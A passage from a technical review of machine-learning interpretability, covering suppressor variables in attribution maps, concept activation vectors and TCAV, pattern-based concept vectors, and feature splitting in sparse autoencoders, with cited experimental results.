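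The table is also a reason to doubt the patch-removal test from the previous section and others like it. Removing x₂ makes the model worse, so such a test would favor a method that assigns importance to x₂. Sparse models don't avoid the problem either. Both weights in the example stay nonzero under a mild L1 penalty, because dropping x₂ would halve the explained variance.

### Tests on data with known answers

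To measure this effect with more inputs, Wilming and colleagues generated 8 × 8 pixel images with a known signal location. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupied the upper left and upper right, so the upper right pixels were suppressors. Correlated noise covered the whole image. The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, fitted linear classifiers and scored the pixels with more than a dozen methods. Their main measure is the chance that a random signal pixel scores higher than a random other pixel, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map.

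At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right. The pattern, FIRM, PatternAttribution and the related method PatternNet came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, with SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) and layer-wise relevance propagation in between. Permutation importance and relevance propagation scored the corner with only the distractor much higher than the corner with only the signal. Confining the signal to the corner it shared with the distractor strengthened the tendency to highlight suppressors.

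These results depend on counting any pixel statistically related to the class as correct. In linear data, covariance measures this relation directly, so the pattern could hardly fail. The test is more informative about the other methods, because it shows how far their maps are from a map of the signal's location. Even at the highest signal strength, the distractor was nearly six times as strong as the signal, and Wilming and colleagues don't claim that the sizes of the errors carry over to other data. The heatmaps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for a single image looked like their average over all images and hardly resembled the image itself, so they may reflect the dataset more than the particular prediction.

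### An extension to non-linear models

A non-linear model has no single filter, because its response to each input depends on the values of the others. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore compute a separate pattern around each example. Their method, PatternLocal, has these steps:

1. Describe the example by a manageable number of features h(x), such as the pixels themselves or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
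2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the example, as LIME does. Its weights w are the local filter.
3. Apply this linear model to the training data, which gives an output ỹ = w·h(x) for each training example.
4. Weight the training examples by their closeness to the example in question and compute the pattern

a = Cov(h(x), ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where the covariance and variance use those weights and λ keeps the result stable when few training examples are close.

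The third step uses the linear model's output rather than the true label so that the explanation is about the network and not just the task.

One illustration has three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so its sign always matches the label. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), which usually gives the suppressor x₃ a non-zero score. But the gradient's entries w₁, w₂ and w₃ satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the local model's output is the variance of d times this sum, so it is also 0, and PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero.

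This proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, whereas the method weights the data by closeness. Very close to a given point, the weighting limits the inputs' variation equally in all directions, so the local covariance matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity and the pattern is nearly proportional to the filter. In the linear example at the start, with normally distributed s and d and a bell-shaped weighting of standard deviation 1, the local pattern is proportional to (2, −1). A wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but makes the explanation less local.

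Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 noisy images in each setting, in which Tetris-like shapes encode the class. PatternLocal did clearly better than all other methods when the class depended on the combination of two shapes' signs. It also did better when the shapes moved and turned under uncorrelated noise. Moving shapes were harder under correlated noise, which creates suppressors. PatternLocal still beat the other attribution methods in that setting, but did no better than two edge detectors, which don't use the network. In a separate test with small images, the researchers gradually replaced uncorrelated noise with correlated noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed about the same, which is good evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressors.

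The results on brain scans are less favourable. A network classified scans by whether their artificial lesions had regular or irregular shapes, so a correct attribution would highlight the lesions. The table shows how far a method's scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and what share of the scores lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

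| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

Over all scores, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and clearly worse than integrated gradients and even the edge detector. It had the smallest distance only among scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. Gjølbye and colleagues consider comparing only these high scores more realistic, since people look mainly at the most important regions. Even so, 83% of PatternLocal's high scores fell outside the lesions, partly because its patches were coarse. Integrated gradients averaged 54%, but with a standard deviation of 43 points, so its few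 high scores were often either right or entirely wrong.

All these figures probably overstate how well PatternLocal works, because the researchers tuned its settings on separate images with known answers, which ordinary applications don't have. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several rivals had none. PatternLocal also needs training data near each example, and a feature must mean roughly the same thing in every example, which is true of brain scans in a standard position but often not of snapshots.

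### Whether the suppressor's score is an error

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think that giving a suppressor a score misleads people for most of the purposes explanations are meant to serve. A doctor who checks a model against medical knowledge may reject a good model because the explanation gives a score to an irrelevant variable. A scientist looking for new causes of a disease may investigate an unrelated variable. Someone following a counterfactual explanation may change a suppressor, which would change the prediction but not the outcome. In the two-input example, the smallest change that lowers the output by 1 is to lower x₁ by 0.5 and raise x₂ by 0.5, and neither adjustment affects s. Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may mark an input as important only if that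 input is statistically associated with the target.

The model does use x₂. If x₁ stays fixed and x₂ rises by 1, the output falls by 1, so there is a case for including x₂ in an explanation of the model. Wilming and colleagues say that most attribution methods are based on this idea of importance as influence on the model's decision, and grant that it can help with debugging. The paper that introduced integrated gradients requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Changing only x₂ changes the prediction, so x₂ must get a non-zero score under this requirement, but the association property forbids one. No method can meet both requirements here.

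Both sides are right, because one is asking what carries the signal and the other is asking what the model uses. The model does use x₂, but its output is s, which is independent of x₂. When the disturbance changes, both inputs change and the output stays the same. The output depends on x₂ only if x₂ and the disturbance in x₁ stop changing together, for example because a sensor is faulty or a researcher ablates an input.

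Confusing the questions can cause mistakes in either direction. Haufe and colleagues mention a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute's information about job performance, or it may be removing the attribute's influence from another input. Suppose x₁ is a test score that combines ability with a bias d against one group, and x₂ records the group. The model x₁ − x₂ removes the bias, so its output is uncorrelated with group. An auditor who takes the weight as proof of discrimination may have the attribute deleted. The retrained model is x₁/2, and its output has a correlation of 0.71 with group. If the rule forbids any use of the attribute, though, the weight is the right evidence and the pattern is irrelevant.

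A developer who makes the opposite mistake might see the zero in the pattern and delete x₂ as useless. Without retraining, the output becomes s + d and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, no better than predicting 0 for everyone. The error also rises to 1 if the sensor behind x₂ fails or starts to report twice the disturbance, and the pattern doesn't show this. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses.

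Patterns can also give a nonzero score to an input that the model ignores. If we add a third input x₃ = s and training still ends with the weights (1, −1, 0), which predict perfectly, the covariances with the output are (1, 0, 1). The score of x₃ is spurious if it is read as showing that the model uses x₃, just as the weight of x₂ is spurious if it is read as showing that x₂ carries the signal. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only inputs with both a nonzero weight and a nonzero covariance, which here leaves x₁. Every input kept this way carries the signal and is used by the model, but leaving out x₂ hides the subtraction, so someone debugging the model should look at both the weights and the covariances.

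The association property is also hard to apply outside the linear case. In the three-input example for PatternLocal, the label is the sign of s₁s₂, and s₁ alone doesn't help predict it, because s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative. All three inputs are therefore individually independent of the label. Taken literally, the property would require a score of zero for each of them, although x₁ and x₂ together contain everything that determines the label. PatternLocal gives both a nonzero score, which seems right, but justifying this requires a broader definition of carrying information. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge in their theoretical paper that complex settings still lack a clear definition of importance. They also note that real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the target. If x₂ in the linear model contained a trace of s, a score of zero would no longer be correct,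 and it isn't clear what the right score would be.

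## Concept vectors in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers often treat the weights of a linear classifier as a concept's direction, although such weights are a filter and the direction is a pattern. The practice goes back to Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They wanted to find out, for example, whether a network's label "zebra" depends on stripes when no single neuron stands for stripes. Their test, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), has these steps:

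1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activation vectors at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra image, compute the dot product of v with the gradient of the "zebra" score. This is the sensitivity, the rate at which the score changes as the activation vector moves along v.
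5. Count the images with a positive sensitivity. Their share of all zebra images is the TCAV score.

A score of 1 means a small step along v raises the "zebra" score for every zebra image, and a score of 0 means it does so for none. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if the images are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removes vectors that change from run to run, but it can miss vectors that are wrong in the same way every time.

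TCAV avoids smearing, because it scores one direction instead of many neurons. The result is only as good as that direction, though.

### A concept that the model ignores

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a two-dimensional example. A model separates classes A and B with the weights (1, −1), so its sensitivity to a vector v is v₁ − v₂. Some examples of class A contain a concept that moves the activations along (1, 1). This raises both coordinates equally and leaves the output unchanged, so the correct sensitivity to the concept is 0.

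The activations also vary along a distractor direction. As in the suppressor example, the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept turn towards being perpendicular to the distractor. When there is hardly any other noise, a distractor along (1, 0) gives weights along (0, 1) and a sensitivity of −1. A distractor along (0, 1) gives weights along (1, 0) and a sensitivity of +1. If the distractor lies along (1, −1), perpendicular to the concept, the weights point along (1, 1) and the sensitivity is 0, which is the correct value.

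The model and the concept are the same in all three cases. Because the model is linear, its gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A researcher would conclude that the concept always counts against class A in the first case and always for it in the second.

Adding independent noise to each coordinate, with the same variance as the distractor, reduces the error in the classifier's vector in the first case to only 18 degrees. However, the sensitivity is still negative for every input, so the TCAV score remains 0. The significance test would not detect this either, since every run contains the same distractor.

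Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern vector instead,

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t),

where a is the activation vector and t is the concept label. Let t be 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activation vectors of the two groups. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) and the variance is p(1 − p), so

h = m₁ − m₀.

The pattern vector is the difference of the class means. A distractor unrelated to the concept has the same mean in both classes, so it cancels. In the example, h points along (1, 1) and the sensitivity is 0 at every angle of the distractor. In a finite sample h is slightly off, so a single TCAV score can still be 0 or 1, but the sign of the sensitivity then varies from sample to sample, and repeated runs can detect this. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a quick way to compute concept vectors that gives the same direction. It takes the vector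 from the mean of all images to the mean of the concept images, which is (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Classifier weights also depend on the scale of each neuron. Multiplying a neuron's values by 1,000 multiplies the concept's effect on that neuron by 1,000, but logistic regression without a penalty divides the neuron's weight by 1,000. For example, if the concept lies along the first coordinate, weights of (1, 0.1) are 6 degrees from the concept's direction. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 changes the weights to (0.001, 0.1), which are 89 degrees from it. Normalising the neurons first would prevent this, but according to Pahde and colleagues people commonly skip that step.

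### Tests with inserted artefacts

To compare the two kinds of vector in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- 12,611 radiographs of children's hands, which the network sorts into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
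- FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic pictures. They defined ten classes of bird, each by exactly one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random.

They trained three standard image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, on each dataset. The concept's true direction for an image is the image's activation vector with the concept present minus the vector with the concept removed. For the birds, they removed the concept by replacing the part that defines it with another.

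The experiments measured alignment as the average cosine similarity between a concept vector and these true directions. They measured separability as the chance that an image with the concept scores higher along the vector than an image without it. The pattern vector was better aligned in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The weights of a support vector machine, the linear classifier usually used for this purpose, separated the images better. Rescaling the neurons improved the alignment of the classifier weights, but the pattern vector remained better aligned.

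The pattern vector was almost certain to score best on the alignment test. If the images with and without an artefact are otherwise alike, the difference of their means estimates the average of the differences that define the true direction. The more useful result is that the vector with better separability had worse alignment, so high classification accuracy is poor evidence that a vector points in the true direction.

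The birds also allow a test of TCAV. A network that recognises these classes has to use the defining parts, so their TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. With pattern vectors, the average distance from 0.5 was the largest possible, 0.5, for all three networks. With classifier weights, it reached this value only for ResNet18. This measure treats scores of 0 and 1 as equal, even though a defining part should count in favour of its class. The test also covers only concepts the network uses, so it can't reveal a false alarm like the one in the two-dimensional example.

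### Correcting a network with a concept vector

A concept vector can also serve to stop a network from relying on an artefact. Pahde and colleagues trained each network for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with an added penalty on the square of its sensitivity to the artefact's vector. If the vector is wrong, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing. They tried four kinds of linear classifier as well as the pattern vector. The results for the inserted timestamp, with logistic regression as the example of a classifier, were:

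| Network | Vector | Relevance on the timestamp | Accuracy with a timestamp on every image | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None (uncorrected) | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| VGG16 | Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| VGG16 | Pattern | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18 | None (uncorrected) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| ResNet18 | Logistic regression | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | Pattern | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
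| EfficientNet-B0 | None (uncorrected) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Pattern | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The relevance is the share of the layer-wise relevance propagation score that falls on the timestamp, with standard errors of about 0.01. For VGG16, the pattern vector reduced the relevance far more than the classifiers' vectors, none of which brought it below 0.54. The penalty had the same weight for all five vectors here, so the difference is probably due to their directions. Logistic regression did slightly better than the pattern vector at reducing VGG16's sensitivity to the timestamp's true direction, which fell from 0.14 before correction to 0.07 with logistic regression and 0.10 with the pattern vector, but this difference is within the error.

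In ResNet18 the relevance hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 19 points on images with timestamps and fell by 8 points on clean images. The network evidently became less dependent on the timestamp in a way that the heatmaps don't show. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose only slightly on images with timestamps and fell only slightly on clean ones. On the radiographs, the pattern vector raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on brightened images from 0.46 to 0.61 but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.79 to 0.74. ResNet18 was more accurate on brightened radiographs with logistic regression (0.74) than with the pattern vector (0.67).

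ISIC2019 also contains real artefacts, such as band-aids. For band-aids, the relevance in VGG16 fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern vector and to 0.43 with the best classifier. With a band-aid pasted onto every image, accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.79 with the pattern vector and to 0.78 with the best classifiers. EfficientNet-B0 had depended little on band-aids, and correcting it with the pattern vector lowered its accuracy by 3 points on both kinds of image. The evidence for correcting models with pattern vectors is therefore strong for VGG16 with an inserted artefact but modest elsewhere.

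Pahde and colleagues recommend using a filter (the classifier weights) to decide whether an image contains a concept, as in a concept bottleneck model, which turns the activation vector into concept scores and predicts the class from them. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses two directions for each concept, one to detect it and one to describe how the network encodes it.

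### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means removes a distractor only if the distractor is unrelated to the concept. Suppose one concept moves the activations by v₁ and another by v₂, and the second occurs in a share q₁ of the images with the first and a share q₀ of the images without it. Then

m₁ − m₀ = v₁ + (q₁ − q₀)v₂.

More images of the same kind won't remove the second term.

Classifier weights can have the same problem. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurately a classifier can detect an object using only correlated features. For each of 148 objects, such as horses, they trained a linear probe on ResNet50 activations from 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without a horse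 that the probe had mistaken for horse images, and trained a second probe to tell these from other images without a horse. Although the second probes were trained without any images labelled as containing the object, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

The average cosine similarity between the two probes' vectors was 0.62. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this to mean that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The similarity is weaker evidence than the 74% accuracy, because they selected the second probe's examples for scoring high along the first probe's vector, which makes the two vectors more similar. But the accuracy shows that a probe can classify a concept well while its vector points toward things that usually accompany that concept.

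One remedy is to train the vectors of many concepts together and push them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from the pattern vectors of n concepts and minimise

L_pattern + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_pattern measures how badly the vectors explain the activations, the rows of C are the vectors, and I is the identity matrix. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between pairs of vectors, so the second term is smallest when all the vectors are at right angles. A further factor β gives extra weight to chosen pairs.

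The experiments used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, and FunnyBirds pictures in which a given beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. Within 300 epochs the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular, and separability fell only slightly on average. It rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". On VGG16 and CelebA, values of α from 0.0001 to 1 worked well, while much larger values severely reduced separability.

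Erogullari and colleagues use separability as a proxy for correct direction. This is questionable because the worse-aligned vectors had better separability in the tests with inserted artefacts. Concept directions in the network also don't have to be perpendicular. If two of them are really 60 degrees apart, forcing their vectors to 90 degrees puts at least one vector 15 degrees or more off.

Their experiments on steering and correction are better evidence. In a network that generates faces, adding the original vector for "necktie" also produced moustaches and glasses, while adding the perpendicular one produced mainly a necktie. In a second experiment, they put a timestamp on 40% of the portraits of blonde people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. By the formula above, the timestamp's pattern vector then contains 0.4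 times the direction of the box, as well as part of the direction for blonde hair, which the network had to recognise. The uncorrected network did poorly when every image had a timestamp. Subtracting the activity along the pattern vector helped only slightly and considerably lowered accuracy on clean images. With the perpendicular vector, the same correction let the network do well on both kinds of image. The comparison covers one network and one artefact, with a β of 100.

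### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, do not force the vectors apart. They ask how much of a layer's variance each concept explains once the other concepts and the outcome are taken into account. Their method works as follows:

1. Standardise every neuron and every label, including the outcome that the network predicts.
2. Find the weighted sum of neurons and the weighted sum of labels that have the greatest covariance. This technique is called partial least squares.
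3. Subtract from the neurons and the labels what these two sums explain, and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the labels, and give any part that several labels share to the one that contributes most.

Whatever remains is the variance that no labelled concept explains.

The researchers tested the method on VGG16 and skin images with an inserted microscope lens. One network had learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. They examined it with images that also contained a timestamp, which had appeared in no training image, so its importance should be 0. They varied the correlation between timestamp and lens from 0.32 to 0.95. The total importance covers 18 concepts and classes, so an equal division would give each one 5.6%. Their method always gave the timestamp less than 1%. The pattern vector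 gave it about 9% throughout, which is stable but wrong. Classifier vectors were less stable, giving it anything from 0.5% to 11%, with large jumps between similar sets of images.

A method could pass this test by giving every artefact a low score. Rane and colleagues rule that out with ten networks, each trained with the lens on a different share of the melanoma images, from 0 to 90%. As that share increased, the importance of the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

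In simulated images, intervening on the process that generates the images gave the true importance of each concept. Compared with these true values, the method assigned 34% and 22% of the importance to the wrong place in the last two layers before the output, while the best of seven other methods misplaced 52% and 39%. At the output itself, an ordinary regression on all the concepts did about as well (14% against 15%).

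The new method also gave encouraging results on brain scans. In a network that predicts age, a probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, while the new method gave it a score of 0.000. A separate statistical test found no significant dependence of predicted age on employment status when true age and the other leading concepts were held fixed. In a network that detects binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, the method identified sex as a shortcut. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated lowered the accuracy to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the smaller training set may account for some of the drop.

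The rule for shared variance also causes errors. If a network uses both sex and income, and the two are correlated, the rule assigns all the variance they share to the stronger concept, so the weaker one looks less important than it is. Standardising each neuron makes the shares depend on the basis, as it does for a linear probe. Rane and colleagues add that their method misses concepts that are encoded non-linearly or that nobody has labelled. Either kind could account for the unexplained share, which is 22% at the output of the age network. Rane and colleagues also leave open whether steering along their directions would have fewer side effects than steering along ordinary concept vectors.

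## Four labelled concepts in sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to use few latents, or small activations, can make it learn several narrow latents instead of one broad one. Suppose texts about science add v to the activation vector, and those about biology also add u, while those about physics also add −u, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with the directions v, u and −u represents each biology or physics text with two active latents, both with the value 1. A dictionary with one latent for biology, along v + u, and one for physics, along v − u, needs only one active latent per text, with a value of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly, but the second has fewer latents, fewer active ones and a smaller sum of activations, so training favours it even though it has no latent for science.

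Researchers call this feature splitting. Over a mixed set of texts, the attribution for science divides between the two latents. Their shares vary with the text, unlike those of a single rotated direction. The whole score falls on one latent for a biology text and on the other for a physics text, so comparing shares would suggest two unrelated concepts.

### Sentences with known labels

Mueller and colleagues measured splitting on text whose concepts they controlled. They wrote a grammar that generated 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. In some versions of the training set, two labels, usually positive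 sentiment and science, occurred together more often than chance. Their correlation ranged from 0 to 1 across versions, while the labels in the test set were always uncorrelated.

The researchers trained several types of SAE on activation vectors from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU type penalizes the sum of the activations. The Top-K type keeps only the largest activations, here 128 of them. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) works on the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences. The researchers also tested SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts, and published SAEs trained on ordinary text. They compared the SAEs with linear probes trained on the labels.

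Two of their measures, disentanglement and completeness, describe splitting directly. Both start from a table of how much each latent contributes to predicting each concept. Disentanglement asks whether a latent carries one concept. It is 1 if the latent contributes to only one and 0 if it contributes equally to all. Completeness asks whether a concept sits in one latent. It is 1 if a single latent does all the work and 0 if all latents contribute equally:

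completeness = 1 − H / ln n,

where H is the entropy of the latents' shares and n is the number of latents. The effective number of latents for a concept, exp(H), is therefore n^(1 − completeness). In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, a completeness of 0.75 corresponds to 10 latents and a completeness of 0.5 to 100.

All types of SAE had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents contributed to one concept, and low completeness, meaning that each concept depended on many latents. Mueller and colleagues trained k-sparse probes on the latents and increased k. For most types, accuracy rose quickly until the probe had about 10 latents, and for the ReLU type it was still rising at 50. A probe can also gain accuracy by averaging several noisy detectors of the same thing, so ten latents needn't correspond to ten subcases of a concept.

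The ReLU result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. Between 41 and 50% of their latents were active at a time, compared with about 2% or less for the Top-K SAEs. But the Top-K and published SAEs also needed about 10 latents, so the splitting doesn't come only from a lack of sparsity.

The probes identified the concepts much better than the best single latent of any SAE. Most methods, including the probes, performed well until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, and then got worse. For two yes-or-no concepts that each occur in half the sentences, a correlation of 0.5 means that the difference of class means for one concept includes half of the other concept's direction. A method can in theory still separate the concepts if a few sentences have one without the other, and the SSAE did so until the correlation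 reached 1. When Mueller and colleagues instead correlated past tense with passive voice, the probes' performance didn't drop sharply until the correlation reached 0.9, so the threshold of 0.5 isn't universal.

### From detecting a concept to changing it

High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose one latent for each label value, such as "science" or "past". They took the one with the highest average gradient times activation, using a probe on the model's last layer as the output. This allows for the fact that the latents that best detect a concept often aren't the ones that best produce it. They then set the latent to five times its highest training activation and used probes on the last layer to measure how all the label values changed. Their selectivity score is

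|change in log-probability of the target| / Σ |change in log-probability of each value of the other concepts|.

A perfectly selective latent would have an infinite score, because the denominator would be zero. The table gives the average score over latents at a training correlation of 0.1, with the best latent's score in brackets.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.25 (1.16) |
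| Top-K | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.75) |

The denominator sums seven to nine values, so at a selectivity of 0.30 a typical unrelated value moved about 40% as much as the target, and at 0.25 about half as much. Raising the training correlation to 0.9 changed these averages little, except for the SSAE on Pythia, whose selectivity rose to 0.62. Correlated training data are therefore not the main cause of the side effects.

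A latent can track one concept cleanly and still change others during steering, because detection uses its encoder weights while steering adds its decoder direction. Suppose sentiment moves the activation vector along (1, 0) and domain moves it along (0, 1). A latent with encoder weights (1, 0) and decoder direction (1, 0.5) follows sentiment exactly and has no correlation with domain, but raising it by 1 adds half a unit of domain. This needn't harm reconstruction, because a second latent with encoder weights (−0.5, 1) and decoder direction (0, 1) can subtract the unwanted domain component as long as its activation stays positive. During steering, the second latent keeps its old value, so it doesn't correct the change.

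Changing a latent can have side effects even when its decoder direction is clean, because later layers may turn a change in one concept into a change in another. This is likely for sentiment and domain, since many of the grammar's phrases depend on both. "The evil sorcerer", for example, is both negative and fantasy.

Some of the measured side effects may also come from the probes. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others, so Mueller and colleagues attribute the side effects to the latents. But a probe's weights only cancel distractors that occur in its training data, and setting a latent to five times its maximum may move the activations in ways that data didn't cover. Reading the steered text would avoid this problem. In one example from Gemma, raising a latent for science turned a "Once upon a time" story into one about a girl with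 a rare genetic disorder. When the latent came from an SAE trained on perfectly correlated labels, the girl was also "brave", which suggests that the latent increased positive sentiment as well. The paper gives only a few such examples.

Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces, but additivity alone doesn't show this. If the output is a linear function of the activation vector, with coefficients c, then adding αd₁ + βd₂ to the vector changes the output by α(c·d₁) + β(c·d₂), whatever the angle between the latents' directions d₁ and d₂. Additivity is automatic for the SSAE because it works on the same layer as the linear probes that measure its effects. The result does show that a researcher who has measured each latent's effects separately can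 calculate the effects, including side effects, of steering two together.

### Hundreds of latents for one concept

Other researchers have reported far more than ten latents per concept. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied a GPT-2 model trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people, covering six relations such as birth city and employer. In an ordinary SAE, the effective number of latents per relation ranged from hundreds to thousands, depending on the layer, and the most active latent accounted for almost none of the total activation.

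They computed this number from average activations, not from attributions, so it includes latents that are active on every question. If 300 latents respond equally to all questions about people and one more responds just as strongly but only to questions about birth cities, the effective number for birth city is 301, even though that one latent identifies the relation perfectly. The count therefore reflects how many latents such questions activate more than how many represent a particular relation.

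A better indication that the relations were split is the mutual information gap, which compares the most informative latent for a relation with the second most informative. For the ordinary SAE, the gap was 0.000 for all six relations, so no latent stood out. However, the gap would also be zero if two latents both identified a relation perfectly.

Single latents were also incomplete detectors in image models. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a shared dictionary of 8,192 latents for three networks: DINO, which processes images, and the image and text halves of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. They required the same latents to be active in all three networks for the same picture and caption. For each of 432 object labels, they then looked for the single latent that best predicted it. In CLIP's image encoder, the average prediction loss was 0.535,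 compared with 0.693 for guessing, so even the best latent usually left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

The strongest examples also made latents look more specific to one label than they were. On average, the most common label appeared on 80% of a latent's ten most activating images but on only 53% of all the images that activated it.

To produce a heatmap for an object class, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues summed all latents that were active on at least 50 images of that class and traced the sum back to the image. This can combine the pieces of a split concept, but it also includes latents for other things that appear with it. For a class as common as "person", these can easily include clothes, furniture or streets. The attributions of those latents can then be non-zero where no person is visible, and are spurious if someone reads them as evidence of a person.

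On photographs from the COCO dataset, heatmaps from summed latents overlapped the true object areas with an average score of 0.137 for DINO and 0.131 for CLIP, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary CLIP similarity, which uses no dictionary, scored 0.157. The shared dictionary lets text guide a heatmap in DINO, which has no text encoder, but summing latents did not locate objects better than ordinary CLIP similarity.

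### Known features and random baselines

Low completeness would be less worrying if the latents were the features that the network uses. Nobody knows these features in real networks, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features. Each feature had a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct numbers of total and active latents, and compared each feature's direction with the closest decoder direction.

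In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the features. Top-K explained no more variance than the others, so explained variance did not indicate how many features an SAE had recovered.

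The contrast was greater when all features were equally common. Top-K recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch rather than the number for each example, explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect Top-K's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. Top-K also came closest on a separate benchmark with correlated features. The test therefore shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features, but not that SAEs always fail to find them.

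For real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which one half stayed random. In one version the decoder directions were random and only the encoder learned, and in another it was the other way round. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The results for BatchTopK in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were:

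| | Explained variance | Accuracy of one-latent probes | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
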